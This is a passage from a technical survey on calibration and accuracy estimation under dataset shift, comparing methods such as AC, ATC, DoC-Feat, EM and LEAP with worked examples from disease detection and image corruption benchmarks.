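When the sea changed, the detectors often stayed confident while their predicted class proportions drifted away from the true ones. AC and ATC missed most of the resulting errors. COT helps most in this situation, which the averaging gives extra weight because periods with high error rates count as much as the more common easy periods. Zang and colleagues also assume that the class proportions stay about the same. A radar that watches a shipping lane one day and an empty sea the next would violate this assumption, and the estimated error could rise even if the detector made no mistakes.

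## How calibration changes as shift grows

AC and ATC failed on the radar detectors because the detectors stayed confident while making many more mistakes. Other neural networks often do the same under shift, and papers usually summarize this as "calibration gets worse". The phrase covers three different claims:

- Calibration error rises, meaning that the ECE is higher on more strongly shifted data.
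- Overconfidence rises, meaning that mean confidence increases relative to accuracy.
- Estimation error rises, meaning that an estimator such as AC lands further from the true accuracy.

AC's bias equals the confidence gap, so all three hold at once for a classifier that is calibrated on source data and becomes overconfident at every confidence level. For other classifiers, one quantity can rise while another falls.

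### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of how well different methods keep a network calibrated under shift. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 kinds of corruption at five intensities). For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature only on clean source data.

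Two of the other methods average several predictions for the same image. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages over many passes. The ensemble here averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives quartiles of the ECE, in percent, over the 80 corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
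| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

For every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruptions grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the lower quartile of the ECE by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 46% and 21%. In percentage points, however, temperature scaling helped more on badly corrupted images than on mildly corrupted ones. It still left a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets with an ECE of about 18% or more, which is far too high for AC to be reliable.

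The ensemble degraded least. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of its calibration error was below the plain network's lower quartile. Extra capacity does not seem to be the reason, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

The ensemble's large advantage in ECE on images did not appear when Ovadia and colleagues tested networks that predict clicks on online ads. They simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. The plain network's median ECE was 9.7%, and the ensemble's was about the same at 10.0%. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the plain network's median to 11.3%.

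### Differences between architectures

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and also found that ECE generally rose as ImageNet images were corrupted more severely. But ECE rose more slowly for the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer families, which don't use convolutions, the local filters that most earlier image networks relied on. This was true both before and after temperature scaling.

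Within most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. One convolutional network had an ECE of 1.85% on clean images after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major influence on calibration, but they did not isolate which part of it matters.

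A small rise in measured ECE can be a sampling artifact. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 test images and 100 bins, so each bin held 400 images. In a perfectly calibrated bin with 95% accuracy, the observed accuracy differs from the confidence by about 0.9 points on average, by chance. At 50% accuracy, the average difference is 2 points. The measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier could therefore rise by about a point just because its accuracy fell. This effect is too small to explain the increases of 10 or 20 points in the 2019 benchmark, but it matters when comparing two networks with low ECEs.

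### Networks that start out underconfident

In the 2021 study, the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family had a lower ECE on more severely corrupted images. It was underconfident on clean images, and the usual movement toward overconfidence canceled part of that error. After temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family.

Minderer and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value. They trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Label smoothing therefore lowered confidence overall, which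 suits one particular amount of shift, but did not help the network adjust its confidence to the amount of shift.

This exception has become more common. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and 9.4% ECE, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for a ViT. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Confidence still rose relative to accuracy in all six, so the newer networks' results contradict the claim about calibration error but not the one about overconfidence.

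An invented example shows the effect on the estimators. A network is underconfident by 9 points at every confidence level, and a shift raises its confidence gap by 7 points. The last two columns assume that the developers first remove the source gap and that the shift still raises the gap by 7 points.

| | Source | Target | Source, recalibrated | Target, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
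| Confidence gap (points) | −9 | −2 | 0 | +7 |
| ECE (%) | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Error of AC (points) | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Error of DoC-Feat (points) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Without recalibration, AC becomes more accurate under the shift and DoC-Feat less accurate. With recalibration, both are off by 7 points, because DoC-Feat already subtracts the source gap. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling on clean images worsened EVA's calibration under corruption, raising its ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5 compared with no scaling. Still, a developer can't count on initial underconfidence to cancel the effect of a shift, since nobody knows in advance how large that effect will be.

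Underconfidence may also disappear when developers adapt a network to their own task. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. ECE rose with the error rate for all four. They take this as evidence that the earlier pattern came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from the architecture. This is in tension with the conclusion of Minderer and colleagues. Neither study varied architecture and training independently across families, so the question remains open. The skin-lesion result is more relevant to a hospital that fine-tunes a standard network.

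### Other recent measurements

The pattern from 2019 still holds for many current vision models, sometimes in an extreme form. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features each encoder extracts from an image, which is a common way to use such models. On clean images, accuracy averaged 84% and ECE about 4%. They then added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

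| Corruption | Mean accuracy, severity 3 | Mean accuracy, severity 5 | ECE at severity 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clouds | 34% | 15% | Above 20% for 15 of 16 encoders |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% | Above 60% for 7 of 16 |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% | Below 20% for 13 of 16 |

Almost every encoder became overconfident. The eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 40.0% under severity-3 clouds. After temperature scaling on clean images, the average was 40.3%. Since nearly all of this error was overconfidence, AC would have overestimated accuracy by tens of points.

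The type of corruption mattered as much as its nominal severity. Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated encoder under clouds, was only average under motion blur. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under clouds, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.07 at severity 3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Minderer and colleagues had found instead that the best-calibrated model families on ImageNet tended to remain the best under shift. The results may differ partly because their models ranged from an early AlexNet to the best of 2021, while the satellite encoders were all fairly well calibrated on clean images and therefore hard to rank.

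These corruptions are synthetic. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on real shifts in eight tasks, including chest X-rays from other scanners and the WILDS tumor patches. Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both source and shifted data. Ensembles again improved calibration on both.

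Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on source data. A method that lowers confidence everywhere would have this effect, much as label smoothing did in the 2021 study.

For models that combine images and text, calibration before any shift depends on how the probabilities are computed. CLIP's raw similarities are almost uninformative as confidences, but Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP with its own temperature was well calibrated on ImageNet for its accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) used degraded images to study two small models that answer questions about images, and found that temperature scaling did not help. Its explanation is that rescaling probabilities cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the original probabilities did not.

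There is less evidence on text classifiers. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to assign newsgroup messages to ten topics and then gave it messages on ten other topics. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise its uncertainty on these. More recently, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on one set of multiple-choice questions and compared calibration methods on three others. Such a test can rank the methods but can't show how ECE grows with shift, because the question sets, unlike the image corruptions, have no natural order of severity. It is therefore uncertain whether text classifiers follow the same curve as image classifiers.

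### Why confidence stays too high

There are several plausible causes, and more than one may be at work in the same network.

**Large logits outside the training range.** The last layer of a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so feature values that never occurred in training can produce large logits. Suppose a two-class network uses one feature, which lies between −3 and 3 on all source images, and the difference between the two logits equals that feature. At 3, the confidence is 95%, and we can use source labels to check that this is about right. If a new stain produces a value of 8, the confidence is 99.97%, but there are no source images near that value to check it against. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 would only lower the confidence to 98%.

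This also suggests why ensembles help. Networks that make similar predictions on source data can extrapolate differently. If one gives a strange patch a 99% probability of tumor and another gives it 1%, their average is 50%. But extrapolation does not explain every case. *CAMA* (2026) found that noise compressed CLIP's image features, so very large feature values better explain overconfidence on unfamiliar content than on noisy images.

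Lehmann and colleagues compared each encoder's features on clean and corrupted images using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the relative arrangement of the images is unchanged. Similarity averaged about 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs, even though both groups lost similar amounts of accuracy. If the features hardly change, neither do the logits, so confidence stays high while accuracy falls.

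The evidence for this cause is a correlation. ECE tended to rise more for encoders with more rigid features under all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six. One encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but was the least prone to confident mistakes on images whose features had moved a lot. The two groups also differed in architecture and in the image alterations used during training, and either could explain part of the difference.

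**A different mix of inputs at the same confidence.** In the earlier scanner example, the network was overconfident on patches from the old scanner and underconfident by the same amount on patches from the new one. A change of mix can therefore cause either overconfidence or underconfidence. It mostly causes overconfidence in published tests because researchers usually choose shifts that make inputs harder. A shift toward easier inputs could make AC underestimate accuracy.

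*CAMA* also found that CLIP's predictions on CIFAR-10 images became more concentrated on one class as noise increased. This is pseudo-label shift, the kind of failure COT was designed to address. The confidence of a single prediction does not reflect this shift because the classifier computes it independently of its other predictions.

A temperature fitted on source data can't adapt as shift grows. Minderer and colleagues calculated the temperature each network would have needed on each corrupted test set. For most networks, it rose with the severity of the corruption, so any single temperature is right for only one amount of shift.

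### Seven classifiers that are not neural networks

Kivimäki and colleagues object that rising calibration error has been shown only for softmax classifiers with temperature scaling. This is slightly overstated. They describe the 2019 benchmark as covering only image classification with several classes, but it also covered text and ad clicks, and it included networks without temperature scaling. The objection is still partly valid because all the classifiers in the benchmark were neural networks.

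Their own experiment used simulated data with two features and two classes. The shift was a pure covariate shift, in which the share of hard inputs rose from 20% to 60%. They trained seven kinds of classifier on 100,000 examples, fitted isotonic regression on another 25,000 and set up DoC-Feat and ATC on a further 25,000. For each amount of shift, they estimated accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 inputs. The straight-line and ring scenarios described earlier come from this experiment.

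The table gives the results for the ring scenario after calibration. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and a support vector machine can draw curved boundaries between classes. XGBoost and LightGBM build many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. The last three columns give each estimator's mean absolute error, in points, when 60% of inputs are hard.

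| Classifier | Accuracy, 20% → 60% hard | ECE, 20% → 60% hard | AC | DoC-Feat | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 80.1 → 51.8% | 0.1 → 27.2% | 26.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1 → 51.8% | 0.4 → 16.2% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Nearest neighbors | 91.3 → 85.5% | 1.1 → 3.4% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| Random forest | 90.6 → 84.4% | 1.1 → 4.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Support vector machine | 92.0 → 86.3% | 0.6 → 1.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
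| XGBoost | 92.0 → 87.0% | 0.4 → 0.8% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| LightGBM | 92.2 → 86.9% | 0.5 → 1.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Calibration error rose for all seven classifiers, but for three of them the rise means little. Kivimäki and colleagues computed the ECE of the best possible classifier, which knows the true probabilities. Sampling alone gave it an ECE of 0.5% before the shift and 0.8% after. XGBoost matched those values, and LightGBM and the support vector machine came close. Similarly, the minimum AC error to expect is about one percentage point, because the accuracy of a batch of 500 varies by chance.

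The likely reason is that these flexible models came close to the true probability for every input. Changing the mix of inputs then can't hurt calibration, which follows from the formula for the change in the curve. Logistic regression and naive Bayes could not represent the ring well, so they gave similar confidences to inputs with very different chances of a correct prediction. In the straight-line scenario, which suits both models, their ECE hardly changed (from 0.4% to 0.6% and from 0.4% to 0.5%).

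This is evidence that calibration can hold under covariate shift, but it is weak evidence about real data, where inputs have thousands of pixels instead of two features, so 100,000 examples cover the possible inputs much more thinly. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that XGBoost and LightGBM did well because the data was simple.

### How closely estimation error follows calibration error

For each estimator, Kivimäki and colleagues correlated the mean estimation error with the ECE over the seven classifiers and four amounts of shift.

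| Estimator | Straight-line scenario | Ring scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC, uncalibrated | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| AC, calibrated | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DoC-Feat, uncalibrated | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| DoC-Feat, calibrated | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ATC, uncalibrated | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| ATC, calibrated | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Once the classifiers were calibrated, the errors of AC and DoC-Feat correlated closely with expected calibration error (ECE). Before calibration, DoC-Feat's error correlated less strongly with ECE in the straight-line scenario, because it depends on the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy, while ECE measures the size of the miscalibration on the shifted data.

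The correlation of 0.99 in the ring scenario is high largely because of logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose errors under shift were many times larger than those of the other classifiers. Without these two, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.75 for calibrated AC. It is not higher because, although ECE limits how biased AC can be, a rise in ECE does not always produce a matching rise in bias. For example, the random forest's ECE rose by 3 points in the ring scenario, but AC's error rose only from 0.9 to 1.5 points, which suggests that overconfidence at some confidence levels offset underconfidence at others. In the straight-line scenario, the random forest's ECE under the strongest shift was lower, at 3.0%, yet AC was off by 2.9 points.

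After calibration, ATC's error had the weakest link with calibration error. This fits the earlier finding that ATC can be wrong even when a classifier is fully calibrated on the target data. But overconfidence still affects ATC, because if a shift inflates all confidences, more inputs rise above the fixed threshold and the estimate goes up whether or not accuracy does.

ATC also needs confidence to separate right predictions from wrong ones, and two studies suggest that severe corruption weakens this separation. Lehmann and colleagues found that discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest for clean images, but this gain shrank to nothing as corruption grew. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) computed the ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and both rose with severity. For correct predictions, the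 ECE is the average of one minus the confidence, and for incorrect ones it is the average confidence. The network therefore became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong. However, a method called TENT was updating the network on the corrupted images, so a fixed classifier might behave differently. If confidence does lose its connection with correctness, it gives AC and ATC little information for estimating accuracy.

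## When class proportions change

COT assumes that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data. AC makes no explicit assumption about class proportions, but under label shift it can fail badly even if the classifier is fully calibrated on source data. Label shift is easier to correct than most shifts because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the classifier's predictions can be used to estimate the new proportions.

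### How label shift biases average confidence

A classifier's recall on a class is the share of that class's members it classifies correctly. Suppose a model for detecting a disease has a recall of 0.9 on ill patients and 0.6 on healthy ones. If half the source patients are ill, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

For simplicity, suppose the model has only two confidence levels, one for each predicted class. It is right for 69% of the source patients it predicts to be ill and 86% of those it predicts to be healthy. If it reports these percentages as its confidence, it is fully calibrated. The table shows what happens when only the share of ill patients changes.

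| Per 1,000 patients | Predicted ill | Of these correct | Predicted healthy | Of these correct | Accuracy | AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source: 50% ill | 650 | 450 (69%) | 350 | 300 (86%) | 75% | 75% |
| Target: 90% ill | 850 | 810 (95%) | 150 | 60 (40%) | 87% | 72% |
| Target: 10% ill | 450 | 90 (20%) | 550 | 540 (98%) | 63% | 78% |

AC moves in the wrong direction both times. When more patients are ill, accuracy rises by 12 points, but AC falls by 3 because the model makes fewer "healthy" predictions, which are its more confident ones.

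To state this in general, let πₖ be the share of class k in the target data, rₖ the recall on that class and mₖ the mean confidence over its members. Then

bias of AC = Σₖ πₖ · (mₖ − rₖ)

Label shift changes only the class proportions πₖ. In the example, mean confidence is 0.71 for ill patients, 19 points below the classifier's accuracy on them, and 0.79 for healthy patients, 19 points above. These errors in AC cancel only when the two classes are equally common.

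AC can still match accuracy if the model has equal recalls. If both recalls are 0.75 and half the source patients are ill, the model has a confidence of 0.75 in every prediction. Accuracy and AC then stay at 75% for any mix of patients. With 90% ill patients, 96% of the "ill" predictions are right but only 25% of the "healthy" ones, and the errors in confidence cancel on average. The ECE also stays at zero because all predictions have the same confidence.

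DoC-Feat would make the same errors as AC in the table because the source gap is zero, but the DoC regression could correct them. Both accuracy and AC change linearly with the share of ill patients, so a line fitted on source data resampled to different class proportions would be exact. Its slope would be about −3.6, so accuracy would rise by about 3.6 points for every point that confidence falls.

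### Estimating the new proportions

The simplest method inverts the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier predicts each class for members of each class. Let q be the share of target patients the model predicts to be ill, and π the unknown share who are ill. The model predicts "ill" for 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, so

q = 0.9π + 0.4(1 − π), which gives π = (q − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4)

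At the new clinic q is 0.85, so π is 0.9. With K classes, there are K such equations to solve. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the method works under label shift because the rates measured on labeled source data also hold for the target data.

The division magnifies random error. With 500 patients, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for q and 3.2 points for π. If the model predicted "ill" for 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the division would multiply the error by ten instead of two.

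The result can also show that the assumption is false. Under pure label shift, the model must predict "ill" for between 40% and 90% of patients, apart from random variation. If it did so for 30% of a large sample, the formula would give an impossible share of −20%. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) also suggests repeating the estimate with different classifiers. They should all give the same proportions, so a large disagreement suggests that something other than the class proportions has changed.

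Expectation-maximization (EM) uses the model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes:

1. Start with the source proportions.
2. For each target input, multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its current estimated proportion to its source proportion, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all target inputs to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

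In the example, the estimated share of ill patients goes from 50% to 61%, 69%, 75% and 79%, and eventually settles at 90%.

EM needs probabilities that are calibrated on the source data, and Moreo notes that EM is very sensitive to their quality. A newer variant, in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), adjusts each input's prediction individually and relies on highly confident predictions being almost always right. It also needs a fairly accurate and well-calibrated classifier.

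### Correcting the accuracy estimate

Once the new proportions are known, one way to estimate accuracy is to reweight the recalls:

accuracy = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

This is the same as weighting each labeled source example by the ratio of its class's target proportion to its source proportion, here 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. An error in the proportions changes the accuracy estimate less when the recalls are similar. Here, an error of 3.2 points in the share of ill patients changes it by only about one point.

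The other way is to adjust the probabilities by the same ratios, as in step 2 of EM, and then average them. For patients the model predicts to be ill, the probability of illness rises from 0.69 to 0.95. For those it predicts to be healthy, the probability of being healthy falls from 0.86 to 0.40. The estimate is

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.87

The accuracy estimate has to be the average adjusted probability of the class the model originally predicted, even if another class is now more probable. For the patients predicted to be healthy, "ill" now has the largest adjusted probability, 0.60. Averaging the largest probabilities would give 0.90, which is the accuracy of a different classifier that predicts "ill" for everyone.

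### The same inputs under covariate shift

Garg and colleagues show with two normal distributions that a label-shift correction can be wrong even when the target inputs fit label shift perfectly. Each input is a single number x. In the source data, class 0 has mean μ₁ and class 1 has mean μ₂, both with variance 1, and class 0 makes up a share α. The target inputs come from the same two normal distributions N, with a different share β:

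p_s(x) = α · N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α) · N(μ₂, 1)

p_t(x) = β · N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − β) · N(μ₂, 1)

This looks like label shift, with class 0 now making up a share β. But covariate shift could produce the same target inputs, as in the earlier example of X-rays with shadows.

In the disease example, suppose the means are 0 for healthy patients and 1.53 for ill ones, and the classifier predicts "ill" above 0.25. This gives the earlier recalls of about 0.6 for healthy patients and 0.9 for ill ones. Suppose also that the classes are equally common in the source data and that β is 0.1.

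| Assumption | Share of target patients who are ill | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | 90% | 87% |
| Covariate shift | 66% | 76% |

If the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the means, both assumptions give an accuracy of 78%, because the recalls are equal. This is an exception to Garg and colleagues' statement that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier.

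The check with different classifiers would not help here, because every classifier would lead to an estimate of 90% ill patients even if covariate shift had occurred and the true share was 66%. Although disagreement between classifiers is evidence against label shift, agreement does not establish that label shift has occurred.

### Calibration error without target labels

Under label shift, one can also estimate the calibration error on the target data without target labels. Let v be the model's probability that a patient is ill. By Bayes' rule, the share of target patients with that probability who really are ill is

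P_t(ill | v) = π · p_s(v | ill) / p_t(v)

The labeled source data give p_s(v | ill), the frequency of the value v among ill patients, which label shift does not change. The unlabeled target data give p_t(v), and the previous methods give π.

In the example, patients predicted to be ill have v = 0.69. They include 90% of all ill patients and make up 85% of the target data, so the share of them who are ill is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.85 = 0.95. Patients predicted to be healthy have v = 0.14, and the share of them who are ill is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.60. The absolute difference between v and these shares averages 0.29 across patients, so the model's probabilities of illness are badly calibrated on the target data.

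LasCal, which Popordanoska and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses the softmax temperature that minimizes a calibration error estimated under the label-shift assumption. But no temperature can fully correct the example. The probability of illness for patients predicted to be healthy must rise from 0.14 to 0.60, and temperature scaling cannot move a two-class probability across 0.5. Adjusting by the class ratios adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can make this change.

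This may help explain Moreo's results under label shift. LasCal had the best average rank of the four dedicated calibration methods in his comparison, but EM did better. For naive Bayes, whose probabilities are often poorly calibrated, LasCal had a lower calibration error than plain EM on nine of ten datasets. Applying LasCal before EM made EM worse on average. Moreo suggests this is because EM needs probabilities calibrated on the source data, while LasCal calibrates them for the target.

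### Solving for the confusion table

Volpi, Moreo Fernandez and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, treat accuracy estimation under label shift as a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the K² cells of a table that gives the share of target inputs for each combination of true and predicted class. In the disease example, the constraints are:

- The cells for each predicted class must add up to the observed share of predictions, 85% for "ill" and 15% for "healthy".
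- The cells for each true class must add up to its estimated proportion, 90% ill and 10% healthy.
- Within each true class, the predictions must occur at the same rates as in the source data.

In the solution, 81% of patients are correctly predicted to be ill and 6% are correctly predicted to be healthy, so accuracy is again 87%. There are more equations than unknowns, and Volpi and colleagues present several versions of LEAP that use different subsets of the equations.

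The full table also gives other measures, such as the share of "ill" predictions that are correct (95%). *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) uses LEAP to choose between models for a given unlabeled dataset. It estimates class proportions with KDEy, which searches for the mix of source classes whose distribution of predicted probabilities best matches the target data's.

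LEAP gives a single number with no margin of error. *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2026) proposes three further methods that also report their uncertainty. Two build on estimators of class proportions, and one is Bayesian.

### Converting one problem into another

Besides the equivalence of calibration and accuracy prediction for two-class models, Moreo proves that both are equivalent to estimating class proportions. A perfect method for any of the three problems would solve the other two:

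- Averaging calibrated probabilities of illness gives the share of ill patients.
- Estimating the share of ill patients separately for each value of the model's score gives calibrated probabilities.
- Estimating the share of ill patients separately for each predicted class gives accuracy. In the example, the shares are 95% and 60%, so accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.87.
- Accuracy within each predicted class gives the class proportions by the same equation in reverse.

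Moreo tested how well these conversions work in practice. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier, and drew test samples of 250 cases, with the share of positives ranging from 0 to 100%. For covariate shift, he trained three language models to classify reviews from one website as positive or negative, then gradually replaced the test reviews with ones from another website. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over his published results for each dataset and classifier.

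| Type of shift | Assuming unchanged accuracy | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | 11 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Covariate shift | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

LEAP had the best average rank under label shift, but under covariate shift it was hardly better than assuming unchanged accuracy. It could also fail under label shift. On one yeast protein dataset, its estimate of naive Bayes's accuracy was off by 32.5 points, compared with 15.9 for ATC.

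DoC did well under both types of shift, but the comparison may have favored it under label shift, as Moreo acknowledges. He fitted DoC's regression on source samples with varying class proportions, drawn in the same way as the test samples. A developer could do the same with any labeled source data, but would first have to know that label shift was the problem.

None of the converted methods beat LEAP or DoC at predicting accuracy under label shift. One possible reason is that each conversion splits the data by predicted class, which leaves fewer labeled examples in each part and less variation in the scores.

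Under covariate shift, the best conversion averaged source-calibrated probabilities within each predicted class and was not significantly worse than DoC or ATC. A conversion based on matrix inversion with probabilities was off by 9.4 points, almost twice the error of assuming unchanged accuracy, so correcting for label shift that has not occurred can be worse than making no correction.

The same pattern held for estimates of class proportions, where the best methods for one type of shift were among the worst for the other. Moreo concludes that users should be fairly sure of the type of shift before choosing a method, and calls for more research on detecting it.

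### When labels and features shift together

Correcting for label shift alone can fail if the mix of patients within a class also changes. Suppose a model's recall is 95% on ill patients over 60 and 70% on younger ones. If the source data contain equal numbers of the two groups, overall recall is 82.5%. At a clinic where all the ill patients are in the younger group, recall is 70%, but an estimate that reweights the source recall would still use 82.5%.

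*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) addresses this with a method called SEES. It assumes a sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features change together, while the other features keep the same distribution among cases that share the same label and the same values of those few features. In the example, ill patients over 60 would look the same at both clinics, as would ill patients under 60, but the share of patients in each group could differ. Label shift is the special case in which only the class proportions change and all features keep the same distribution within each class.

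Both versions of SEES, SEES-c and SEES-d, consistently estimated performance more accurately than existing methods. In many of the tests, however, the researchers created the shift by choosing new proportions for the label and one feature, then resampling the original data to match, which guaranteed that the assumption held. The assumption also suits tabular data better than images, since a new stain or scanner can alter every pixel.

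### Calibrating each predicted class separately

MOVAL, the tool by Li and colleagues, does not estimate the new class proportions. Instead, it corrects the confidence separately for each predicted class, as in their version of DoC-Feat. Networks trained on imbalanced data typically have too much confidence in predictions of common classes and too little in predictions of rare ones. Let aⱼ be the share of source predictions of class j that are correct. MOVAL can apply this idea to several estimators:

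- For temperature scaling, it chooses a temperature Tⱼ that makes the mean confidence of these predictions equal aⱼ.
- For DoC-Feat, it subtracts an offset dⱼ, the mean confidence of these predictions minus aⱼ.
- For ATC, it chooses a threshold tⱼ so that a share aⱼ of these predictions lies above it.

On target data, the predicted class determines which parameter applies. This works if accuracy within each predicted class stays the same, but label shift changes that accuracy. In the disease example, the model is already calibrated separately for "ill" and "healthy" predictions on source data, so class-specific temperatures and offsets would leave the estimate at 72% instead of 87%.

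Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on the same 197 shifts, mostly synthetic corruptions, that they used to compare ATC with AC and DoC-Feat. In their imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, but the calibration data were balanced. Ordinary moles made up 67% of the skin-lesion training collection and between 34% and 99% of each of the seven test collections.

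The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over four scores: confidence, entropy, the Doctor score and energy.

| Method | All 197 shifts: shared parameter | All 197 shifts: one per class | Skin lesions: shared parameter | Skin lesions: one per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC with temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| DoC-Feat | 10.40 | 9.76 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
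| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Class-specific parameters helped ATC much more than the other methods. Li and colleagues describe the overall figures as means over the three tasks, but the figures match their detailed results only if each of the 197 shifts counts equally. With that weighting, the seven real skin-lesion collections make up less than 4% of the average, and the errors on them were considerably larger.

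In a more direct test of changed proportions, the target data contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, again with corruptions. Class-specific parameters reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. For ATC with confidence as the score, the error fell from 23.1 to 15.7. The remaining errors are large enough to show that calibrating each class separately does not replace a correction for label shift. Li and colleagues call MOVAL comparatively robust to changes in class proportions, but say it generally works best when the proportions match, because its parameters are closely tied to the confusion matrix.

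Li and colleagues also combined three calibrated estimators by averaging their class probabilities. Averaged equally over the three tasks, this ensemble's error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Most of this improvement came from the class-specific parameters, since class-specific ATC after temperature scaling had an error of about 3.2 points on its own. They chose different ensemble members for different tasks and measures, so the ensemble may do less well on a new task.

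Calibrating each class separately requires enough labeled examples of every class, and Li and colleagues recommend about 60 per class. If some classes are too rare, MOVAL can share one parameter among several classes that the network predicts about equally often.

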